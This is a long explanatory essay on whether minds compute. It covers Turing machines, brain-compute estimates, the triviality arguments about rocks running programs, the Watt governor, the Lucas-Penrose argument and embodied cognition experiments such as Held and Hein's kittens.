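# Can a mind be measured as compute? Computation, consciousness and the role of the body

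## What does it mean to say that a mind computes?

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is a computing system and that thinking is a kind of computation. Thomas Hobbes speculated about a similar idea in the seventeenth century. The modern version dates from 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computing machine. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that networks of brain cells carry out computations, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea into debates about mind and body in the 1960s. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes it as both the main paradigm in cognitive science today and one of the most contentious.

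Much of the dispute is about the body. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computing systems cannot have common sense, understanding or practical skill. In *The Embodied Mind*, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the computational approach altogether because they thought an organism's mind was closely tied to its body and to the metabolism that keeps it alive.

The question also has a practical side. Forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tried to estimate how much computing a brain does, so that they could predict when computers of that capacity would be available. Carlsmith (2020) took up the same problem at length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. Such estimates don't depend on whether the computational theory of mind is true, but explaining why requires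 a fairly exact idea of what a computation is.

### Rules and states

A computation is a process that turns inputs into outputs by a rule defined over states, whatever the states are made of. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives a very simple example. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second, so it has three positions. A lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. The wheel's position is the state, the lever is the input, and the lamp is the output. The whole rule can be written as a table.

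| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

The table leaves out the metal, the size of the wheel and the strength of the spring. A person moving a bean between three cups could follow the same rule, and so could a circuit with three voltages. Turing used Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer that worked by wheels and cards, to show that a computer need not be electrical. He concluded that the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems is only a superficial similarity.

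Turing modelled his computing machine on a person, a clerk doing sums with a book of fixed rules and as much paper as the job needs. The Turing machine of 1936 reduces that clerk to essentials. An endless tape, divided into cells, holds the symbols. A scanner sits over one cell at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. It can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell to the left or right. The symbol in front of it and its current state determine what it does next and which state it enters. Turing argued that some machine of this kind can follow any procedure that a person could follow mechanically with pencil and paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports almost universal agreement with him since. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other, given a coded description of it, and a laptop can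 do the same within the limits of its memory.

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system, in the same sense that the wheel and the laptop are. It doesn't claim that the head contains a tape like a Turing machine's. Unlike a Turing machine, a mind takes in light and sound, moves muscles, has a finite memory and does many things at once. Nor does the theory require that a mind be programmable in the way a laptop is, since most Turing machines aren't programmable either.

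### Four different claims

The phrase "the mind is a computer" can express any of four claims.

- The matching claim: a computer could do what a brain does, input for output.
- The thinking claim: thinking is computing.
- The consciousness claim: consciousness is computing, so that anything which performs the right computation is conscious.
- The counting claim: a brain's work can be stated as a number of operations.

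The matching claim has the widest support, but it is not true by definition. Each Turing machine has a finite description, so one could put all the machines in a numbered list. There are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers for any such list, so computers can calculate only a tiny portion of them. A brain might in principle do something no Turing machine can, and a few writers, including Roger Penrose, have argued that human brains do. Carlsmith assumes the matching claim is true, as most scientists do.

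Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, finds no agreed definition of intelligence. A rough standard is enough for estimating how much computing it would take to match human intelligence. This standard defines general intelligence by results alone, as the ability to perform the range of cognitive tasks that people can perform, including learning new ones. Carlsmith's examples are writing code within an hour to solve a complex software problem, reviewing a scientific paper within a week, and getting a perfect score on a hard mathematics competition in six hours.

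A computer can match another system without copying it exactly. Turing conceded that the nervous system doesn't move in discrete steps as his wheel does, and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse might make a large difference to the output. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked by continuous motion. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer when asked for the value of pi, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

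Even if the matching claim is true, the thinking claim could still be false. An astronomer's program can predict the positions of the planets years ahead, but nobody concludes that the planets compute their orbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) likewise notes that rocks, rivers and ecosystems do not necessarily compute just because a computer can model their behaviour. A brain might be similar, in that a big enough computer could imitate it even though the brain itself does something other than compute.

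The philosopher Ned Block made a related point about machines. He imagined a device that would pass for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a stored list of sensible conversations, and so would have no more intelligence than a filing system. The list would be impossibly long, but the example only has to be coherent. If it is, a machine could say what a thinker would say without thinking.

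Some critics go further and argue that a computer could only ever mimic thought, just as a simulated storm leaves the ground dry. The comparison seems weak for much mental work, because a program that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and a valid simulated proof is a proof. The comparison is more convincing when applied to simulated pain.

Pain brings in consciousness, which in this debate means felt experience, such as tasting salt or having a headache. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) proposes, as a hypothesis for experiment, that consciousness is a functional property of computing systems capable of "second-order perception" (roughly, perceiving their own perceiving), whatever those systems are built from. Someone could accept that thinking is computation and still reject this hypothesis, holding, for example, that planning a route is entirely computation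 but the weariness felt halfway along it is not. Turing allowed that there is a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it before deciding whether a machine could hold a conversation. Carlsmith likewise leaves consciousness out of the definition of a task, so even a system that matched a perfect estimate of the compute needed for such tasks might feel nothing.

### How much computing does a thermostat do?

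The last of the four claims, the counting claim, is the hardest to clarify, partly because the word "compute" has two uses. As a noun it means a quantity of computing. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ as litres differ from litres per second. Neither unit measures memory or the connections that carry data, and a fast processor sits idle if it lacks the memory to hold its data or the connections to fetch them in time. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has enough of both.

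A bimetal thermostat, the sort found in old heating controls, contains two strips of different metals bonded face to face. As the room warms, one strip expands more than the other, so the pair bends. At the set temperature, it breaks an electrical contact and the boiler turns off. It is not obvious how to measure this process in FLOP/s.

If we describe a thermostat by its task, it compares the temperature of the room with the temperature set on the dial. Each comparison takes one subtraction and a check of the result's sign. Rooms warm slowly, so one comparison a second is enough, and the task requires 1 FLOP/s.

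But if an engineer wants to know why the contact chatters when the room is close to the set temperature, the movement of the strip matters. Calculating the bend a hundred times a second, with a formula that has ten arithmetic steps, takes 1,000 FLOP/s.

Finally, suppose we model every atom. Six grams of steel and brass contain roughly a tenth of a mole of atoms, or about 6 × 10²². One operation per atom per update is far too few, and a trillion updates a second is too slow to follow the vibration of atoms in a metal, but even at those rates the model would need 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP/s.

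All of these figures describe one strip bending in one room. Choosing among them means deciding what a substitute would have to get right, and the physics of the strip can't settle that. A chip that does one subtraction a second could replace the strip if the aim is a warm house, but not if the aim is to learn how the metal fatigues. The strip itself performs no subtraction, at least in any obvious sense. Whether a physical object really computes or can merely be described that way is a separate question. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, remarks that the intuitive line between laptops and brains on one side and rocks and buckets of water on the other is harder to justify than one might expect.

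Carlsmith uses a bridge to make a similar point about equivalence. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one existing brick bridge, can count its bricks and conclude that that number is enough, though a more efficient design might need fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel instead, we can't say how many bricks it is "equivalent" to until the person asking says more about what they want to know.

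The counting claim therefore has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that some number of operations per second is enough to do what a brain does. If the matching claim is true, this follows, because some program does what a brain does and running it takes some number of operations per second. Carlsmith looks for a number of this kind, which does not require that brains do anything resembling arithmetic. The ambitious version is that a brain has its own number of operations per second, as it has a weight. The matching claim does not support this, since two programs can give the same outputs with very different numbers of operations.

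### The brain as a thing to be counted

Choosing a description is harder for a brain than for a thermostat, and basic anatomy shows why. A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Its branches, called dendrites, collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries outgoing ones. A synapse is a junction where the end of one neuron's axon meets another cell, typically at a dendrite, across a very narrow gap.

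Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Signals arriving at the synapses raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps, producing a spike. The spike travels down the axon to its far ends, where it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap to the next cell and shift its voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that shift in one number, the weight of the synapse, which changes with the past activity of the two cells.

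The standard figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains and showed that a sample this small is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and its results imply an average between 61 and 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of compute, because the highest of these values is less than twice the lowest, and the choice of level makes a far bigger difference.

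One could track only spikes and weights. That treats a spike as simply present or absent. Turing called the same treatment of light switches a "convenient fiction", because a switch passes through positions between on and off that we can ignore for most purposes. It is less clear what we can ignore in neurons. Some recent evidence indicates that what passes across a synapse can depend on more than whether the cell fired. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and affect whole groups of cells, and the brain's other cells, about as numerous as the neurons, may contribute to its tasks too. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose figures Carlsmith reports, estimated the computing power needed to imitate a brain at several levels of detail. They got 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the activity of whole populations of neurons, and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which is 10²⁸ times as much, for one that follows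 the random behaviour of single molecules.

We could pick a level for the thermostat because we knew what it was for. Carlsmith notes that nobody knows what task most circuits in the brain perform, especially those away from the senses and muscles, and without that knowledge it is very hard to say which simplifications are harmless. Working out how many operations per second would be enough therefore takes evidence and lengthy argument.

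The amount of computation attributed to a mind also depends on which parts of a person are counted. In this debate, "the body" normally means everything outside the brain, including the limbs, heart, gut, glands and skin, and the needs that come with them, such as food, warmth and rest. Brock, a roboticist, dislikes this division. He points out that the brain is itself part of the body, and that the retina begins to process an image before any signal leaves the eye. He accepts that intelligence is computation and thinks the body does some of it. Carlsmith estimates only the computation needed to fill the brain's role, even in tasks that also require a body. A computer that met this estimate would still need something to fill the body's role in those tasks.

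### Training and running

Machines that learn use computation in two stages, training and running. During training, a computer works through a great many examples and adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs are good. Running is the use of the system afterwards. ResNet-152, a network that recognises what is in a photograph, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. Training takes more computation mainly because it consists largely of running the system over and over. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, for example, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself while it learned.

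An estimate of what a brain does in FLOP/s describes the compute needed to run a system. It also bears on training, since a system that takes more compute to run takes more compute for each hour of practice. Calculating the total for training also requires an estimate of how much practice the system will need, and a person who solves a problem in an hour has had years of practice.

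## Does the brain compute, or can it only be described that way?

If the thinking claim is true, a brain must really compute. It isn't enough that someone could describe it that way, as an engineer can describe a thermostat's bending strip as doing subtraction.

### Why think that brains compute?

John Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* gives one of the clearest statements of the case that the brain computes, though Searle himself rejects it. A person can do long division consciously and a machine can go through the same steps without any consciousness, so for this task at least, a person and a computer follow the same procedure. Perhaps seeing, understanding speech and sorting things into kinds are also procedures, which the brain follows without our noticing. Psychologists could look for these procedures by writing programs that do what people do, then checking whether the programs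 and people go through the same steps.

Findings from neuroscience fit this picture fairly well. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex. Some cells fired strongly when a bar of light tilted one way and hardly at all when it tilted another. Someone who knew only how such cells fired could guess the bar's angle fairly well, so the cells carry information about it.

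Carrying information is not enough for computing, though. Miłkowski's *Objections to Computationalism* uses a minimal notion of information, in which anything that can vary has some, and the amount is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its state. In this sense, all physical causes pass information to their effects, so a footprint carries information about the shoe that made it. To compute, a brain must also transform the information according to a rule.

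Another reason to think that brains compute is that different materials can often perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A corkscrew can be made of steel or brass, but not butter, because it must be stiff enough to pull a cork. Computation has a stronger property called medium independence, which means that any material that can show the right pattern of changes will do. Turing's three-position wheel and the bean moving between three cups have only that pattern in common. Searle collects extravagant examples from his opponents, including Ned Block's logic circuits built from cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn's pigeons, trained to peck as a Turing machine. If thinking is also medium independent, it shouldn't matter in principle that brains consist of cells.

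The best evidence that thinking might not depend on the material that carries it out comes from artificial neural networks, programs in which simple units pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects could predict a good deal of how cells in a monkey's visual system respond to pictures. Neal Anderson and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini take such similarities to show that silicon can carry out much the same computations as nerve tissue. Chirimuuta (2026) quotes them in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* and objects that the networks reproduce only a few of the abilities of the brain areas they model, and that they learn at very different rates from animals.

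Even if a computational model predicted the brain perfectly, that would not show that the brain computes, just as an astronomer's program that predicts the motion of planets does not show that planets compute. Miłkowski makes the more limited point in favour of the computational theory that scientists can test and reject a computational model of the brain, which they can't do with a metaphor. He also notes that the theory doesn't require a brain to load programs or have anything that corresponds to software. A single AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, computes without either.

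### The rock that runs a program

A rock lying in the sun warms up a little every minute, so in four minutes it passes through four physical states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we call states 1 and 3 "A" and states 2 and 4 "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as a computer does when it runs a program that alternates between two states. Nothing about the rock makes that labelling better than any other. If we instead call states 1 and 4 "A", state 2 "B" and state 3 "C", then in the same four minutes the rock has gone through A, B, C, A, the cycle of Turing's wheel with the lever off.

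Hilary Putnam, who had helped bring the computational theory into philosophy, turned this trick into a proof in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof. It concerns finite-state automata, which are programs that consist of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam takes a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and divides the time into seven stages. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice, and one can label each stage with whichever state a program calls for. Putnam concludes that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton that has no inputs, which would mean that rocks have minds if running the right program is enough to have one.

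Searle similarly argues that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program. A big enough wall would be running whatever program the brain runs. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain, as it could simulate the weather or the stock exchange. But he objects that calling the brain a computer explains nothing about it if the stomach and the state of Kansas are computers too.

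Chalmers replies that the labels record only what happened to the rock on one occasion. An object runs a program only if it would also have followed the rule in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled and entered a state with no label, whereas a working wheel would still have moved to its next position. The problem is worse for the parts of the program that never ran. The table for Turing's wheel gives the next position for the lever on as well as off, but no part of the rock is a lever, and the labels don't determine what the rock would have done if someone had pulled one.

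Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument, and partly succeeds. He adds a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed series of states regardless of outside conditions, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the dial supplies extra states to represent the parts of the program that never ran. With the dial at 1, the ticks stand for the sequence that did occur, and with the dial at 2 they stand for a sequence that starts from some state not yet reached. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every program that takes no inputs. Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the lack of inputs. Without them, each state can lead to only one other, so a wind-up toy could go through the same kind of sequence, whereas a person would have done something different if the world had gone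 differently.

Inputs make arbitrary labelling harder but not impossible. If an object keeps a record of everything that has been fed into it, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and one can again label those states at will. Oddly, by the standard so far, a device with such a record and a dial that answers zero to every number also runs a program that checks whether each number is prime and then answers zero anyway.

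To exclude such cases, Chalmers uses what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rule determines the next value of each part from the previous values of the parts. A brain, with its billions of interacting neurons, is an obvious candidate for implementing one. An object that fakes such a program has to grow very quickly. If the program has three parts, each region of the fake has to record the previous state of all three, so the object triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

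*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen defenders of the computational theory. They generally concede, as Chalmers does, that labels alone are not enough to show that a system computes, and they add a further condition. The impossibly large fake would still meet Chalmers's condition, and ordinary computers that move data around in memory might not, because no fixed region holds a given item. He also doesn't claim to have shown that minds arise from this sort of causal organisation, or that a description in discrete steps can capture that organisation.

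Some critics doubt that events which never happen can matter so much. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about whether blocking a connection that a brain was not using at the time would change the person's experience. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* criticises Chalmers for relying on unrealised possibilities. The worry is serious for experience but seems less serious for thinking, since a large part of our evidence that someone understood a question is how they would have answered a different one.

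Searle expected replies like Chalmers's. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but that a deeper problem would remain, because being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass and an observer has to assign it. He is right that a voltage counts as a 1 only by convention. But relabelling the voltages doesn't change which physical states cause which others, and Chalmers's test examines that causal pattern. Most objects run several programs at once, and an observer can choose which of them to talk about but can't make the object run a new one that way. Miłkowski points out that if observers could, nobody would need to buy a new computer. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if everything computed everything, it could still be informative to say that an object runs a certain program, relative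 to a particular way of regarding it.

### What a computer is for

Many things still pass Chalmers's test, including the thermostat, which counts as a very simple automaton. Piccinini gives a narrower account in *Physical Computation* (2015), where a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process medium-independent states according to a rule. He uses "function" as biologists do when they say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. A rock has no function, so it is not a computer. A stomach has one, but digestion depends on particular chemicals, so a stomach is not a computer either. A pocket calculator qualifies because its function depends only on differences between its states, which gears could provide as well as voltages do.

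Piccinini's mechanistic account may still count too many things as computers. He presented it to other philosophers online in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, and a reader asked whether it implies that simple enzymes compute, or that some organisms compute when they move towards light. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley identifies two possible meanings of "medium independence" and argues that the account fails on both.

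We know that only the 0s and 1s matter in a calculator because people designed it that way, but nobody designed the brain. Piccinini thinks that the spikes of neurons are medium-independent, and models that follow only the spikes do leave out most of a cell's chemistry. Chirimuuta, following Maley, points out that modellers leave things out for convenience, and that this doesn't show that the cell itself works independently of the chemistry. Zoe Drayson has objected to arguments of this kind. She accepts that the material affects how a brain processes information, but says that a computation is by definition a formal pattern, so a brain's computations are just as medium-independent as a laptop's. That is a fair point about any computations the brain performs, but it doesn't show that the brain performs any. On Piccinini's account, whether the brain is a computer depends partly on how much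 its chemistry matters, which is a question for biologists.

### The steam engine's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a mind may be more like the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady than like a computer. A steam engine slows down when its load increases and speeds up when the load falls. A device could correct this by computing. It would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, and move it.

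Watt's governor has a vertical spindle, geared to the engine's flywheel, with two hinged arms that each carry a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the rising arms gradually close the valve. The engine then slows, the arms sink and the valve opens again. At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), l is the length of the arm in metres and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 25 centimetres long, an increase from 67 to 76 turns a minute raises them from about 37 degrees to about 52.

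The relation is more complicated while the speed is changing, because the angle of the arms alters the valve, the valve alters the speed of the engine and the speed alters the angle, all at once and continuously. Van Gelder preferred to model this with differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity is changing at any moment. He found no step at which the governor measures, compares or decides. Supporters have since given similar explanations of working memory and of why infants keep reaching for a toy in its old hiding place after watching someone hide it in a new one.

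A continuous process can still be computation. A rule can be defined over states that vary smoothly, and analogue computers such as the differential analyser solve equations with continuous quantities. Miłkowski notes that the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, was also analogue. So a brain that doesn't work in discrete steps may still compute. The governor fails Piccinini's test of medium independence because it has to control steam, which it couldn't do with weightless balls. But Maley holds that analogue computation in general depends on its medium. If he is right, Piccinini's definition seems to exclude machines that are generally called computers.

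The governor shows that a device can regulate something well without evident calculation. It is weaker evidence about minds, partly because it does only one thing. Simon (2024) adds in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that programmers can build some of the same dynamics into artificial neural networks. One example is the Hopfield network, whose units influence one another until the network settles into a stable pattern. A brain could be computing while it settles in this way.

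### Could a brain do what no algorithm can?

An algorithm is a procedure that a Turing machine could follow. If brains could do something that no algorithm can, both the matching claim and the usual version of the thinking claim would be false.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians can do something no computer program can, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books. It relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that, for any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list, some true statement of arithmetic can't be proved from those axioms.

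*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay hostile to the computational theory, gives the argument in roughly these steps.

1. Suppose that some program M proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that an ideal mathematician could prove.
2. By Gödel's method, one can construct a statement G that M cannot prove, but which is true as long as M never proves anything false.
3. The mathematician can see that M never proves anything false, and so can see that G is true.
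4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the first step. M could have been any program, so no program matches the mathematician.

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if M is reliable, so the mathematician still has to know that M is reliable. Real mathematicians make mistakes, and a program that matched one of them would presumably make the same mistakes. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors on reflection. But correcting the errors they notice doesn't tell them that none remain. Miłkowski adds that Gödel's own results rule out any general method for deciding whether a system is free of contradiction. Even the hostile essay concedes that the argument depends on strong assumptions about ideal insight.

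Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith start instead from the complexity of the world. Weather, markets and living things change their own parts, draw in energy from outside and react to tiny differences in their starting conditions. In a 2022 book, they argue that no program can model such systems accurately enough to predict or engineer them. Simon reconstructs two arguments from this premise. The first is that people cope with such systems but a computer could do so only by modelling them accurately, so brains are not computers. The second is that a brain is itself such a system, so no program can emulate it, and it is therefore not a computer.

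Simon grants the premise about modelling but rejects both conclusions. He replies to the first argument that "coping" is ambiguous. If it means mastering the weather, people don't cope; they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella and hope for the best. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a computer can follow them too.

He answers the second argument by distinguishing between copying one particular brain and producing something of the same general kind. A computer can generate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. His other example is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it could not reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer.

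He also points out that artificial neural networks are hard to predict for similar reasons. One slightly stronger connection could change a decision and everything that followed. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a system isn't computing.

Simon's replies seem to answer both arguments as he reconstructs them, but they don't show that the brain is a computer. He also discusses only intellectual coping, not bodily coping such as keeping one's balance.

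### Computable but too expensive

Landgrebe and Smith's premise could be about problems that are not computable, which no program can solve however long it runs, or about problems that are computable but would take more time, energy or machinery than anyone has. Finding the shortest route through 30 cities by checking every order is computable, but there are about 2.7 × 10³² orders, and a machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need more than eight million years.

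*Is the Human Brain a Computer?* (Topper, 2023) applies this distinction to physics. One thesis is that a digital computer can simulate any physical system, and a stronger one is that it can do so efficiently. The stronger thesis is probably false, because ordinary computers seem unable to simulate certain quantum algorithms efficiently. Other systems that appear to solve hard problems quickly have turned out to be more limited. For example, when the shape with the smallest area is hard enough to find, a soap film forms one that has less area than similar shapes but may not have the least possible. There is no convincing evidence that the brain relies on quantum algorithms, and Topper sees no other reason to expect that simulating it would take exponentially more resources than the brain itself uses.

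A simulation can require too much computation to be practical even if the amount doesn't grow exponentially, and Chirimuuta's main argument is about this kind of practical limit. She calls a system practically medium-independent if it has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material and that is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do. She thinks no description of the brain meets both conditions. Current neural networks are feasible but leave out too much. A model of all the relevant molecules might leave out nothing important, but it would take too much computation to run at the scale of a brain.

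She expects this on evolutionary grounds. Suppose someone signals with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four bits, at some risk of misreading. But this richer code depends on how arms move, so it is harder to transfer to a flag or a candle. Nervous tissue needs a lot of energy, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, so natural selection would have favoured cells that put as many of their physical properties as possible to use. Much of the signalling in the brain does consist of local chemical reactions that use little energy. The brain reserves spikes, which use more, for fast messages over long distances. If selection worked in this way, a description that left out the chemistry would leave out some of the thinking.

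Chirimuuta cites about 17 watts for a brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is over 100,000 times as much. But the brain's efficiency is weaker evidence that cognition depends on the details of cell chemistry. That chemistry also keeps cells alive, so natural selection could preserve it even if some details don't affect what an animal can learn or do. She also cites a very simplified model of visual cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. And a company with its own power station might be able to run a simulation that needs more energy than any animal could supply. Chirimuuta acknowledges that someone still needs to estimate the resources required to simulate the chemical signalling in a circuit along with the electrical signalling.

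Her conclusion applies only to human-like intelligence, by which she means the intelligence of a system that has consciousness and understanding and gets them by approximating the brain's own procedures. She allows that digital networks might have an "alien" intelligence. A machine that matched people's results by different means would therefore satisfy the matching claim without contradicting her argument. But if she is right about the chemistry, anyone who wants to copy the brain's own workings will need something closer to the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

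### Neuroscience on a microchip

Neuroscientists try to find out which features of a brain matter by recording from it, mapping it and studying what happens when parts of it are damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a chip that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s. They simulated the chip, which has about 3,500 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and had it run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

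Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a researcher might study the effects of brain damage. Some losses made no difference, some stopped every game and some stopped only one. A transistor of the last sort helps with a simple operation that one game happens to need and the others don't, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as the activity of Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied with the angle of a bar, although those transistors had no direct part in setting the brightness. Further statistical analysis picked out real features such as the chip's clock signal. None of these methods revealed how the chip is organised into stores for numbers and circuits for arithmetic.

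The chip certainly computes, and these methods could not reveal how. Their failure to show what a brain region computes is therefore not good evidence that it computes nothing. A neat correlation between a cell's activity and a stimulus is not good evidence that anyone has found the computation either. A neuroscientist could fairly object that a brain is not much like a chip, since it can often work around the loss of a single cell, and that three video games are a poor substitute for carefully chosen experiments. But Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at once, and nobody has the equivalent of either for a human brain.

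## How does the body take part in thinking?

Everyone agrees that coffee, a fever or an empty stomach can change how well a person thinks. People disagree about whether the body only helps or hinders the brain's thinking, or is part of the thinking itself.

"Embodied cognition" usually refers to a family of views on which the body outside the brain plays an essential part in thinking. Supporters of these views make three claims of very different strength. The influence claim is that the body causally affects thinking. The membership claim is that some bodily processes are themselves part of thinking, as some brain processes are. The replacement claim is that a body's interactions with the world achieve what cognitive scientists usually attribute to computation inside the head. If that is right, explanations of thinking should leave out symbols, inference and inner representations (states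 that stand for things).

Almost everyone accepts the influence claim, including "classical" computationalists, who think the mind works on language-like symbols. Finley's *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors* (2025) explains that, on their view, the body can supply the mind with input and raise or lower its capacities, but takes no direct part in reasoning. The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou hold different forms of the membership claim, but both still explain thinking partly by inner representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* lists the philosophers Anthony Chemero, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin among the supporters of the more radical replacement claim, along with van Gelder, who proposed the steam governor as a model of the mind. Some of the supporters' favourite examples come from the roboticist Rodney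 Brooks.

### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on whether an animal can learn to guide its actions by sight just from seeing its surroundings move past, or has to move on its own. They used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs spent a few hours a day in the light before the experiment but couldn't walk around during those hours.

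Held and Hein then put each pair of kittens in a carousel for three hours a day, inside a drum with striped walls and a bar that turned on a central post. One kitten wore a harness at one end of the bar and walked where it liked. The other sat in a small box at the opposite end, and the mechanism copied the walking kitten's movements to the box. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go by, but only the kitten in the harness caused this by walking.

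The walkers learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, as normal kittens do, but the riders did not. Held and Hein also placed the kittens on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a surface just under the glass on one side and a long drop on the other. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the riders showed no consistent preference.

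The riders could see. Their eyes followed moving objects, and after two days of walking freely in a lit room they behaved normally. They had failed to learn how to guide their bodies by sight, which is narrower than learning to see. The experiment is good evidence that self-produced movement matters for this kind of learning, though being carried may also have made the riders less attentive. It supports only the influence claim, because walking may have taught the kitten's brain how its own steps change what it sees, and a brain that had learned this could perhaps do the rest by itself.

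### Can a notebook be part of a mind?

Barsalou's version of the membership claim concerns concepts. He holds that thinking of a lake partly reactivates the brain areas that were active when the person saw, heard or swam in one. Several findings fit this view. In a 1998 experiment by Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis, people pressed a button with their left or right index finger to report whether an object, such as a pan, was upright or upside down. They were quicker when the handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, although its direction was irrelevant to the question. Reading the word "kick" activates brain areas that control kicking, and magnetic stimulation of such areas can affect how well people understand the word.

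Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza reply that the activity may merely spread to the motor areas from wherever the brain handles the word's meaning. Similarly, "bachelor" may bring to mind an untidy flat, though that isn't part of the word's meaning. But Finley cites recordings in which the motor activity appeared 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word, at the same time as other signs that the brain was processing its meaning, which makes a late side effect less likely. Even if this activity is part of the concept of kicking, it takes place in the brain, and the leg itself may contribute nothing once the concept has formed.

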